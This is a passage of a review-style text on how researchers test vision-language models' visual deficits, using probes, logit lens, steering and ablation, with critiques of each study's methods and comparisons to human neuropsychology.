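Image swaps reveal little about reasoning if a model cannot read either image properly. Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs tested vision more directly in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025). They gave 51 tests from six clinical and experimental batteries to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared the scores with those of healthy adults.

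The models recognised ordinary objects at least as well as people did, but had trouble comparing the lengths of lines or matching unfamiliar shapes. They could name single letters but often failed when letters overlapped. GPT-4o and Claude had significant deficits on 18 tests, and Gemini on 16, by the usual clinical rule.

Storrs told the University of Auckland that a person with these scores would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, D.F.'s condition. But people with that diagnosis usually have trouble recognising objects too, and only a few patients show the models' pattern.

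The pattern is a single dissociation, and task differences might explain some of it. Most of the naming tests involved whole objects, while the tests of simpler vision usually required comparisons, and some had only five trials. Storrs suggests that captions in the training data often name objects but rarely describe the exact position of a line. Uneven training alone could produce such a gap, as in Bullinaria's networks.

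The models usually did better than chance on stimuli that were mostly absent from their training data, which suggests that they used the images in these tests. But the tests scored only the answers, not the written reasoning, so they cannot show whether an answer depended on the explanation.

In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) collected 150 puzzles made of shapes and patterns and examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written solutions. Of its correct answers, 29% came with a misreading of the picture, and only 54.8% came with error-free reasoning.

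A model may answer correctly after a misreading because the answer did not depend on the text, because the misread detail did not matter, or because it guessed correctly. Kanade and Ganu did not correct the misreadings to see whether the answers changed, so their result does not rule out any of the arrangements. A wrong description also does not prove that the model encoded the shape wrongly.

They also built a larger set of simple visual tasks. People scored 94% on the flat images and 97% on realistic 3D scenes, while none of the eleven models reached 60% on either. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are newer than those in the clinical tests. GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, failed almost half of the tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* with the images in view.

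Kanade and Ganu also found that turning an open question into a multiple-choice one raised accuracy from 23.2% to 41.8%. Random guessing is a simpler explanation than the one they give, reliance on cues in the task instead of visual analysis. With four options, a model that knew 23.2% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score about 42%.

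## Visual information found inside the model but missing from its answer

When a model misreads a picture, it may not have encoded the detail it got wrong, or it may have encoded the detail but based its answer on something else. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the model's answers alone, so they look for the detail in its internal activity, usually with a probe.

### Training and testing a probe

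To build a probe for pedestrians, researchers show a model many street scenes, some with a pedestrian and some without, and save the vector *h* that each scene produces at one layer. They then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the following is high for scenes with a pedestrian and low for the rest:

Probability of a pedestrian = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

*w* · *h* multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe can classify new scenes, the layer contains information about pedestrians.

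The test scenes have to differ enough from the training scenes, because a vector has thousands of entries and a probe can use them to memorise its training examples or to recognise a street that happened to have pedestrians in it. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) guarded against both in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They used a driving simulator to make scenes identical except for one detail, trained most of their probes on eight simulated towns, and tested them on a held-out town.

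A probe can also score well by using the question instead of the image. If questions about pneumonia usually come with scans that show it, the probe can predict a good deal about the scan from the words alone. A classifier given only the text measures how much, and the probe has to be more accurate than that classifier. Theodoridis and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the same question about both versions of a scene.

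A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading off something the model has worked out. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. No model could have encoded these labels in advance, so success at this control task measures what the probe can memorise:

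Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Experimenters could give each X-ray patient a random label and test the probe on a second scan of the same patient. A probe that scored 90% on nodules and 85% on random labels would be poor evidence that the model had encoded nodules.

### Never encoded, or encoded and not expressed

Theodoridis and colleagues tested five small models, one of them in two versions, with questions such as whether a pedestrian was ahead or which of a truck's blinkers was on. They compared the models' one-word answers with probes that read the last layer's vector at the final position, which a model turns into its answer. They called it a perceptual failure when both the probe and the model did badly, and a cognitive failure when the probe did well but the model did not.

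Probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres and less well at 30 to 50 metres, but in most layers they could barely detect which way the pedestrian was walking. With a truck 5 metres away, the probe for InternVL3.5 identified the active blinker almost perfectly, while the model's answers were close to chance.

A made-up example shows how the same vector can give a probe the right answer and the model the wrong one. Suppose that two entries matter. Entry *p* is always 1 and reflects a habit of answering "left". Entry *v* is 1 when the right blinker is on and −1 when the left one is. The model answers "left" whenever this lead is positive:

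Lead of "left" over "right" = 2*p* − *v*

The lead is 3 when the left blinker is on and 1 when the right one is. This difference is never enough to change the answer, so the model always answers "left", but a probe that reads *v* is always correct.

The term "perceptual failure" covers both information the model never encoded and information its image encoder captured but its language model failed to turn into a usable form. Ovis2.5 had the second problem with direction of movement. When Theodoridis and colleagues kept the left and right halves of the image separate, probes could recover some information about direction from the image encoder at short distances, but probes on the language model's layers did much worse.

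The pedestrian probes identified whether a pedestrian was present in 168 real street photographs with 81.5% to 97.6% accuracy, so they had learned more than the simulator's peculiarities. The researchers had no comparable photographs for testing the blinker probes.

### A blue banana called yellow

A model's prior knowledge of the world can outweigh an image, just as a habit of answering "left" can. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of up to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. A model that called the banana yellow was answering from that prior knowledge.

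The researchers used the logit lens to track both answers through each model. After every layer, they applied the model's final output step to the vector at the last position, which gave scores for "blue" and "yellow" as if the model had to answer at that point. On average, "blue" took a stable lead between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. It was still ahead at the last layer for 58% of the pictures in the smaller InternVL2 and 96% in LLaVA-OneVision.

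At this crossover, the answer based on the image begins to score higher than the answer based on prior knowledge. In the failures, "yellow" scores higher at the final layer, but the study does not identify a layer at which the visual answer falls behind.

Probes could read the colour well before the crossover, from layers only 10% of the way through every model, with an AUC above 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). By the middle layers, the AUC exceeded 0.99. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between pictures a model got right and pictures it got wrong.

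Nooralahzadeh and colleagues got much the same result with a cruder measure, the distance between a model's vectors for the altered picture and for the normal one. The average distance for successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for failures, and distance predicted individual outcomes barely better than chance (0.528 on the same scale). Distance is affected by any difference between the two pictures, so the probes are better evidence about colour.

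Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also describe a "double dissociation", but they use the term for a contrast between two correlations. Across seven models, the success rate was strongly related to the final lead of "blue" over "yellow" (a rank correlation of 0.847) and not significantly related to encoding strength (0.198). The study used only one task and did not damage any part of the models. Success also means that "blue" finishes ahead, so the size of its lead was almost certain to predict success. Seven models are too few to show that encoding strength makes no difference.

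They show a single dissociation, between encoding the colour and naming it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports similar behaviour with visual illusions, where many models keep the same answer after the visual evidence changes. That result is based only on the models' answers, so it could reflect either kind of failure.

### Shapes without names

Prior knowledge is less help when the task is to find the same point in two photographs. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, connected four image encoders to the same language model and compared each full model with its encoder. For the matching tasks, they took the encoder's vector at a marked point in one picture and chose the most similar of the vectors at four points in the other. This required no training, so the readout could not have learned the task. These are the results for the encoder DINOv2:

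| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in a changed view | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match the style of two artworks | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

The same readouts also worked on vectors from the connector and most of the language model's layers, so the information was not lost after the encoder. But the comparison favours the encoder, because the researchers gave its readout the exact positions of the points, whereas the full model had to find the labelled dots, compare them and name a letter. Some of the gap may therefore be a resource artefact.

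Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly solved this problem in *VLMs Need Words* by using the same matching task with familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, and with computer-generated squiggles that have no name. In both cases, the model had to find the labelled shapes.

| Model and shapes | Internal readout | Direct answer | Answer after chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, familiar | 100% | 54.1% | 97.3% |
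| Qwen3-VL-2B, squiggles | 74.2% | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, familiar | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, squiggles | 86.1% | 57.1% | 37.7% |

Squiggles were harder for the readout too, but the larger model's direct answers fell by 43 points while its readout fell by 14. Difficulty finding labels cannot explain that difference. Shahgir and colleagues think the models turn what they see into words and then compare the words. Logit lens results support this for familiar shapes. In one model, the lens decoded the vector for a star as "triangle", then "pointed" and finally "star" as the vector passed through the layers.

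As the last column shows, writing out its reasoning helped the smaller model greatly with familiar shapes but lowered the larger one's score on squiggles by 19.4 points. Shahgir and colleagues found that when the models had no name for a shape, they described it inaccurately. The reasoning therefore affected the answer, and it used less of the visual information than the direct answer did. However, the two versions of Gemma 3 did slightly better on squiggles after reasoning.

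The result was similar but weaker for photographs. When a point had an obvious name, such as a bicycle pedal, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 65.3% correctly after reasoning, compared with 68.6% for the readout. For points without a name, it answered 47.9% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the readout.

### Counts that differ from the stated number

Models also misreport numbers, even though numbers have names. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) showed four models pictures of one to nine objects. They trained one set of probes to predict the true count, another to predict the number the model would give, and a third to predict whether the model would be wrong.

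The probes for the true count scored above 80% on average, except for the simplest type, which put the count on a single straight scale. They performed best in earlier layers than the probes for the stated number did. The two sets of probes also relied on largely different directions in the vectors, as *p* and *v* do in the blinker example.

El-Shangiti and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's concern that probes can learn the task themselves, and respond that simple probes did about as well as one with 512 intermediate units. This makes it less likely that the larger probe was doing the counting, but a random-label test would have been more direct. The two InternVL2 models are the most informative cases because they gave the right number for only 24% to 43% of the artificial pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B answered most of them correctly, so it is not surprising that probes could find the count inside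 that model.

### Does the model use what a probe can find?

The main objection to all these results is that a probe may find information the model never uses. In a set of X-rays, for example, a probe might detect which hospital took each scan, even if the hospital had no effect on any answer. Only experiments that change the encoded information can show whether the model uses it.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of their models on an image of a blue banana, replaced the vectors at one layer with those from a run on a yellow banana, and let the models continue. Between 60% and 84% of answers switched from the colour in the image to the colour expected from prior knowledge. Replacing only the vectors at image positions had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only those at text positions changed at most 2% of answers. The models were therefore using the encoded colour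 when they answered correctly.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the errors. Both the inserted image information and the model's prior knowledge favoured "yellow", so the swap could never have turned a wrong "yellow" into "blue". The absence of any such reversal in 900 trials is therefore not evidence of a one-way mechanism, though Nooralahzadeh and colleagues interpret it that way.

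They came closer to addressing the errors with steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's vectors. They used the average difference between the vectors for altered and normal pictures, so they did not need to know the answer to each question. This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points in the three models they tested. A second method, which strengthened 50 patterns of activity linked to the altered pictures and weakened 50 linked to the normal ones, gained at most 3.8 points, in InternVL2, where it corrected 14 of roughly 48 errors and introduced three new ones. Steering worked better in early layers than at the crossover, where it had almost no effect.

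El-Shangiti and colleagues reported a larger gain, though in only one model, InternVL2-1B. They changed its vector *h* as follows:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *s* · *d*

Here *s* is the typical size of the entries in *h*, *α* sets the strength, and *d* is the direction from the probe's weights for the stated number to its weights for the true one. Accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46% on pictures with mixed shapes and colours and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets, whereas using random directions in place of *d* did not help.

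However, the researchers needed the true count to calculate *d*, so they may have supplied the right answer instead of drawing out one the model already had. The result shows that this direction can control the model's answer. To show that the model's own count affects its answers, they would have to remove or swap the encoded count and check whether the stated number changed accordingly.

They also used their error detector to decide when to tell a model that its answer was definitely wrong and ask again. This improved accuracy by up to 15.6 points, but telling a model that its answer is wrong also helps it by ruling out one number. On the set with mixed shapes and colours, InternVL2-1B rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, a gain of 5.3 points. If a perfect detector had flagged every error and the model had then picked at random from the other eight numbers, the gain would have been about 9 points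 (73.5% × 1/8). The 5.3-point gain is therefore no evidence that the model went back to a correct count.

Steering can change written descriptions as well as short answers. Theodoridis and colleagues asked Ovis2.5 to describe a rural road and shifted its vectors in the direction their probe associated with no pedestrian. The person disappeared from the description, but the red barn and the cornfields stayed. Directions for the number of objects and the active blinker also worked, while those for orientation did not. This is good evidence that the probes had found something the text depends on, but it does not show that steering would correct the errors the researchers call cognitive failures.

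*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the model's attention in deep layers to find the relevant part of an image, then masks the rest, without needing the right answer. Accuracy improved in four model families, so some errors must have come from evidence that was available but underused. But masking distractions also makes an image easier to interpret, so the gain does not show how much of the detail the model had encoded before the masking.

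Fu and colleagues also tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Tuning the language model helped most on nearly all the tasks, which fits their view that it had not been using information available to it.

Shahgir and colleagues tested their explanation about names by training Qwen3-VL-2B to name each squiggle, using pictures and tasks unlike those in the matching test. Its matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings as names, 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects. Gemma 3 4B also improved, from 30.5% to at least 41.0%, but it did best with random strings, reaching 65.1%.

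Names were unnecessary, though. After training directly on matching squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 98.7% on new ones of similar complexity. It also scored 62.8% to 99.4% on mazes, which it had never seen in training, compared with 24% to 37% before training. These experiments show what a model can learn to use, but they are weaker evidence about the original model, because the training may also have improved how it encoded the shapes.

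The interventions provide good evidence against the objection for correct answers about colour, where exchanging the encoded information changed the output. The evidence is weaker for wrong answers, because steering corrected only some of the colour errors and the larger gain in counting depended on knowing the correct answer.

### Do invented images have two causes?

Researchers can also use probes to look for signs that a model is ignoring an image it has. Ben-Levi and colleagues used probes to argue that the invented descriptions known as mirages come from two processes. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the wording of the question. In the other, it forms a "spurious image", a false internal representation of visual content, and answers as if it had seen that content.

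They worked mainly with Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and asked each model the same questions with and without the image. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the with-image response mirage-like. If it said without the image that it could not answer, they labelled the with-image response normal. These labels are only a rough guide, because a model might read a scan properly and still give the answer it would have guessed.

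To stop their probes from relying on the topic, they reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the wording changed the label, which gave them pairs of responses to the same image and nearly the same question. Probes on the models' main vectors distinguished the two labels correctly 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The pairs mattered because without them, a simple classifier that counted the words in the responses beat the corresponding linear probes every time, scoring 68% to 82% on all the labelled responses. On the pairs, this text-only baseline scored 45% to 67%, below the probes in every comparison. But the probes' advantage on the pairs was sometimes under 2 points, and a better text classifier might have closed it.

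Another kind of probe, which read the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, reached 98%. However, the researchers had defined the labels by comparing responses with and without the image, so this probe may have picked up that comparison.

The case for two causes starts from differences between benchmarks. Probes generally did best on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses needed an image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question alone helped a model towards the correct answer:

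Prior Harnessing Index = log Pr(correct answer | question) − log Pr(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The radiology questions made the model less confident in the correct answer, so Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that its mirages on VQA-RAD came mostly from spurious images.

The inference can fail because the index covers only correct answers. For example, a question about pneumonia might strongly push a model towards "yes" when the scan is clear. The index would then be negative even though the answer came entirely from the text.

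One of their tests also fails to support the distinction. They trained separate probes on questions that needed an image and questions that did not. If the two groups involved different processes, each probe should have scored higher on its own group, but all four combinations of training and test questions scored between 58% and 61%.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no sign of mirages in the image encoder or the connector either, so any spurious image would have to form in the language model. They present the two causes as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to future work. Ahmed and colleagues, who reduced mirages through training, also describe this explanation as a hypothesis.

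A direct test could start with a probe that detects pneumonia in real scans. If the probe also responded when a model reported pneumonia without being given a scan, the model would have something like a spurious image. Researchers could then remove that signal and see whether the model still reported pneumonia. If it stopped, it had been using the signal. If it continued, the text of the question would be the more likely source.

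### Do the two gaps form a double dissociation?

Asadi and colleagues found that models fluently describe images they never received, while the blue-banana study found that models can answer wrongly even when they encode the visual evidence well. Together these results do not form a double dissociation, although they resemble one. A double dissociation requires the same measures in both cases, but the first result concerns whether descriptions are fluent and the second whether answers are accurate.

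| | Image content inside the model | Fluent answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image missing | Absent | Usually spared | Impaired to varying degrees |
| Blue banana called yellow | Present | Spared | Lost |

The blue banana case shows no impairment if the second measure is fluency, because "yellow" is a fluent reply. If the second measure is accuracy, a missing image usually impairs that too. G.Y. and the patients with Anton's syndrome also looked like a double dissociation because what counted as a report changed between them.

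Even a comparison of accuracy alone would be misleading, because the models that got the banana's colour wrong were not damaged. The researchers sorted the answers into right and wrong afterwards. Suppose a model encodes the colour in all 100 pictures and names it correctly in 90. The ten errors form a group with perfect encoding and 0% accuracy. Any imperfect step between encoding and answering would produce such a group, so it has the same weakness as H.M.'s pattern, which is that a single route also predicts it.

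The other premises are almost as weak. Asadi and colleagues tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on questions in 20 categories, while Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested open models on colours and sizes. Combining the results assumes that all these models work alike. Experimenters could have avoided this universality assumption by using one model throughout. The blue-banana study also measured short answers, not chains of thought, so it has no measure of reasoning to compare with the loss of the image.

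A proper test for a double dissociation would ask one open model the same questions under two interventions. Probes would measure what the model had encoded from the image, and a separate score would measure whether its reasoning followed from its own description, even if that description was false. The first intervention, blanking the image, would remove the encoded content but might leave the reasoning coherent. The second would need to make the reasoning incoherent while probes could still recover the image's content from the model. Researchers could look for such an intervention by ablating parts of the language model.

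## Ablation studies of language and vision-language models

Whether an ablation result looks like a dissociation can depend on which parts of the model the experimenter removes, how they choose those parts and what they put in their place. The parts can be whole layers, attention heads, single entries in the vectors or individual weights. Experimenters can also remove a kind of content, as a 2026 Anthropic study did with the J-space, the internal contents that a model is disposed to put into words. Some researchers ablate the parts one by one, while others first look for the parts that respond most to a task.

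### A value for the missing activity

Later layers still need an input after an ablation, so removing a unit means giving it some other value. In this invented example, two units determine an X-ray model's answer:

Lead of "yes" over "no" = *u* + *v* − 20

Unit *u* is 12 when the scan shows a nodule and 8 when it does not. Unit *v* is always 10. The lead is therefore 2 with a nodule and −2 without one, and the model is always right. For a scan that does show a nodule, three common replacements have these effects:

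| Replacement value | Lead after replacing *u* | Lead after replacing *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | −8 |
| The unit's average | 0 | 2 |
| The unit's value for a scan without a nodule | −2 | 2 |

The other two replacements show that only *u* carries information about the scan. Setting either unit to zero makes the model answer "no", but for *v* this happens because the rest of the model was trained with *v* at 10, and a zero puts it in a state that never occurred in training. Zeroing alone would therefore make both units seem to matter for detecting nodules.

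Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, criticize many ablation studies for setting a unit's activity to zero. Activity is rarely zero, so a drop in performance may come from the abnormal value rather than the loss of what the unit contributed. Replacing the activity with its average is usually safer, but the average can be abnormal too. If a unit's activity is always either 0 or 20, its average of 10 never occurs. Using the unit's activity on another input avoids this problem because the model produced that value, but the result then depends on which input the experimenter picks. For example, taking *u* from another scan with a nodule would change nothing.

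### Units that respond more to sentences

Neuroscientists find the language areas in a person's brain by comparing its activity while the person reads sentences with its activity while they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long. They counted each entry in each layer's output vector as a unit, which gave 131,072 units for Llama-3-8B (32 layers with 4,096 entries each). They ranked the units by how much more active each one was for sentences than for made-up words, relative to how much its activity varied.

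They then zeroed the top-ranked units in ten models and, as a control, zeroed the same number of units picked at random from the rest. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing a random 1% of its units. After losing the top 1%, it produced strings of "fool". Zeroing only the top 0.125% of units, about 164 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, caused a large drop in scores on three sets of language tests, while the random control had little effect.

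The control shows that it matters which units a model loses, but not that the damage was specific to language, because a model that can only write "fool" would presumably fail any test that needed a written answer. Among the language tests, scores fell far more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether it is positive or negative than on two tests of inference, though scores could not have fallen much on a test where the intact models were already near chance.

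Hanna and colleagues suspect that the method picked up something other than language. Language models contain a few outlier units whose activity is up to 20 times that of others in the same layer, and even recording their values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. A search for large differences in activity is likely to find these units, and zeroing them would severely damage the model whatever their function.

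The ranking that AlKhamissi and colleagues used partly protects against this. If a unit's activity were 20 times as large, the difference between sentences and made-up words and the variation would both grow 20-fold, so the unit's rank would stay the same. Outliers could still have been among the top units for other reasons, and the random control would probably not have revealed this. If a model had ten outliers, a random 1% of its units would miss all ten about 90% of the time. A better control would use random units with equally strong activity, or replace the language units' activity with its average.

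### Units chosen for social and mathematical reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other people's minds. They found reasoning units in only three of the ten models and units for understanding other minds in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier study, examined these abilities more closely in 11 language models and five vision-language models with between 3 and 90 billion parameters.

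To find social units, the researchers compared the model's activity on ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about a photograph that no longer matched the scene. Both kinds of story involve an outdated representation, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. To find mathematical units, they compared activity on hard and easy sums. They then zeroed the 1% of units with the strongest response, the 1% with the weakest, or a random 1%.

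Zeroing the most responsive units did not lower scores significantly more than the controls did. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the *least* responsive units did the most damage. On all three social tests, zeroing the mathematical units caused a larger drop than zeroing the units the researchers had picked for social reasoning.

Without that last comparison, any drop on the social tests after losing the "social" units could have passed for confirmation.

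One likely reason is the small number of stories. Even if no unit responded differently to the two kinds of story, about 1% of units would pass a test with a 1% false alarm rate, the same share that the researchers zeroed. Jamaa and colleagues recommend a wider range of material. Zeroing may also have distorted the comparison. If the least responsive units included some with strongly negative activity, setting those to zero would have changed them a lot.

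The two teams also scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues checked which of the given answers a model assigned the highest probability, whereas Jamaa and colleagues had the models write their choice. A damaged model might still assign the highest probability to the right answer but fail to write it properly. Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language units, so their results cast doubt on the method for other abilities but do not overturn the original finding about language.

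### Do grammar and reasoning have separate circuits?

The two men with severe aphasia could still solve number puzzles, which suggested that people can reason without working grammar. Hanna and colleagues asked whether language models also separate grammar from reasoning. They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five "formal" tasks and five "functional" ones. The formal tasks included following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and giving the plural of the made-up word "trult". The functional tasks included naming capitals, remembering which object was in which box, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

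For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough for the model to do the task. They kept those connections intact and replaced the activity in all the others with values from a contrasting input, such as "The key on the cabinet". If *m* is the intact model's score, *m*₀ its score when every connection carries the contrasting input, and *m*꜀ its score when only the circuit is intact, then:

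Faithfulness = (*m*꜀ − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀)

In one example, the three scores are 3.51, −2.41 and 3.29, which gives a faithfulness of 0.96. Hanna and colleagues added connections to each circuit, starting with the most important, until its faithfulness reached at least 0.85. Average circuit sizes ranged from 0.4% to 4.75% of a model's connections.

They compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that belong to either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task performs another. These are the medians:

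| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the direction |

If the formal tasks shared a single grammar network separate from reasoning, their circuits would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with those of the functional tasks. The actual overlap was low everywhere, partly because the circuits differed in size. The smallest averaged 0.40% of connections and the largest 4.75%, so their overlap would be only about 0.08 even if the largest contained all of the smallest. The researchers also measured how much of one circuit lay inside another and, in Llama-3, rewrote the functional tasks without ordinary language, for example as "1842 < 18". They found no grammar network with either approach.

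Cross-task faithfulness gave more support for a division. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks grouped separately from the functional ones. The pattern was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single units. They conclude that there is no unified grammar network, but that formal tasks draw on a shared pool of mechanisms, though not every task needs all of them.

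The division is weak in absolute terms. A median of 0.11 means the circuit for one grammar task typically recovered only about a ninth of the model's performance on another. The method identifies connections that are sufficient for a task, whereas showing a dissociation with lesions requires testing what the model can still do without those connections. Every circuit in the study included all of the model's feed-forward networks, the small networks that process each position separately. Removing a whole grammar circuit might therefore damage reasoning badly, even though that circuit cannot do the reasoning tasks by itself.

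The functional tasks also required only the next word or number, with no chain of thought, so the study provides little evidence about the mechanisms behind written reasoning.

Merely finding different activity for language and reasoning would be even weaker evidence. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained probes that distinguished ordinary language from sums with 100% accuracy in every layer after the initial word vectors. But their probes were just as accurate at distinguishing sums in digits from the same sums in words, and hardly anyone would infer from that result that there are two separate systems for arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues say that an intervention that harms only fluency or only reasoning would be stronger evidence.

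### Do damaged models resemble patients with aphasia?

If language models divided up language as the brain does, damaging them might produce familiar kinds of aphasia. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, using five models with about a billion parameters each. They damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time, either one of four attention matrices or one of three feed-forward matrices, by setting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights to zero. The damaged models produced 112,426 outputs in response to 20 prompts adapted from clinical tests. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

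| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a smaller set scored by speech-language pathologists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model outputs did.

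This contrast reflects how small language models write at least as much as how damage affects them. On prompts that called for several sentences, the group of symptoms that includes loops, stock phrases and drifting off topic averaged 33.4% in the damaged models and 32.3% in the intact ones. Symptoms of meaning averaged 4.3% and 4.4%. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops, and the averages for the damaged models include many lesions that had almost no effect, especially in the last 30% of the layers.

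Roll and colleagues also report that attention and feed-forward lesions produced different mixtures of symptoms. The difference was small but reliable over thousands of outputs. Given the symptoms from a single lesion, a classifier correctly identified the lesion type only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

To test whether the use of zeros mattered, they replaced weights in one model with their overall average instead, and the results were similar. But that average is so close to zero that the replacement values were only about 0.2% of the size of the original weights, so this was nearly the same as setting them to zero. When they used the average of each row or column, the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage was much less similar to the original (about 0.4, compared with 0.81 for the overall average, where 1 is identical).

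Other studies from 2026 report closer matches to patients. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two models on the speech of people with Broca's aphasia, which is typically halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, which is fluent but makes little sense. They ranked each model's units by how much each unit contributed to this training, then damaged up to 2% of them. This lowered scores on a text version of a standard aphasia test more than random damage of the same size did.

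That score combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so it measures how severe a deficit is, not which type of aphasia it resembles. The intact models scored about 94 out of 100, and anything below 93.8 counts as aphasia, so a one-point drop would be enough for a diagnosis. The units that contribute most to learning patients' speech may also be important for language in general. Ranking units by their contribution to learning healthy speech would have tested this. The evidence for distinct types is mainly the models' answers to one question, "How are you today?", to which one model with "Broca's" damage said little more than "yes".

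Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared damaged models with stroke patients' brain scans. They trained a statistical model on the patients' data to predict the location of brain damage from the kinds of errors a patient made. Then they added random noise to the weights of LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, and used the statistical model to predict a lesion from LLaVA's errors in naming pictures and completing sentences. They compared each predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The predicted lesion matched these patients better than it matched five random patients in 67% of the naming conditions and 68% of the sentence conditions.

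The design makes this result hard to interpret. The statistical model learned from patients which lesions go with which errors, so it should predict similar lesions for similar errors, whatever their source. A made-up list of error rates might pass the test just as well. The same problem applies to the finding that errors of meaning led to predicted damage in one set of brain areas and errors of sound in another, because the statistical model had also learned that link from the patients.

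Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used the same vision-language model for a more demanding comparison. They asked whether the damaged model and 88 patients gave the same kinds of response to the same pictures, from a set of 175. They predicted that errors of meaning would match, but that similar-sounding words (such as "mat" for "cat") and unrecognisable made-up words would not, because LLaVA has no stage for assembling speech sounds.

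Six of eight response types matched to some degree, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The two predicted exceptions had correlations of 0.11 and 0.08, neither significantly above zero. The difference between matching and non-matching types is less certain than it appears, because the plausible range for similar-sounding words (−0.04 to 0.26) overlaps the range for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46). When the researchers left out failures to respond, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the model's.

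These findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the researchers counted different things as a match. Patients and damaged models can do poorly on the same pictures, as Yang and colleagues found, yet fail on them in different ways. Roll and colleagues found that some lesions looked like a type of aphasia when they selected lesions for that resemblance, but the differences were far larger when they compared all the symptoms of all the lesions. None of these results justifies inferring that a model is organised like the brain.

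### When the rest of the model compensates

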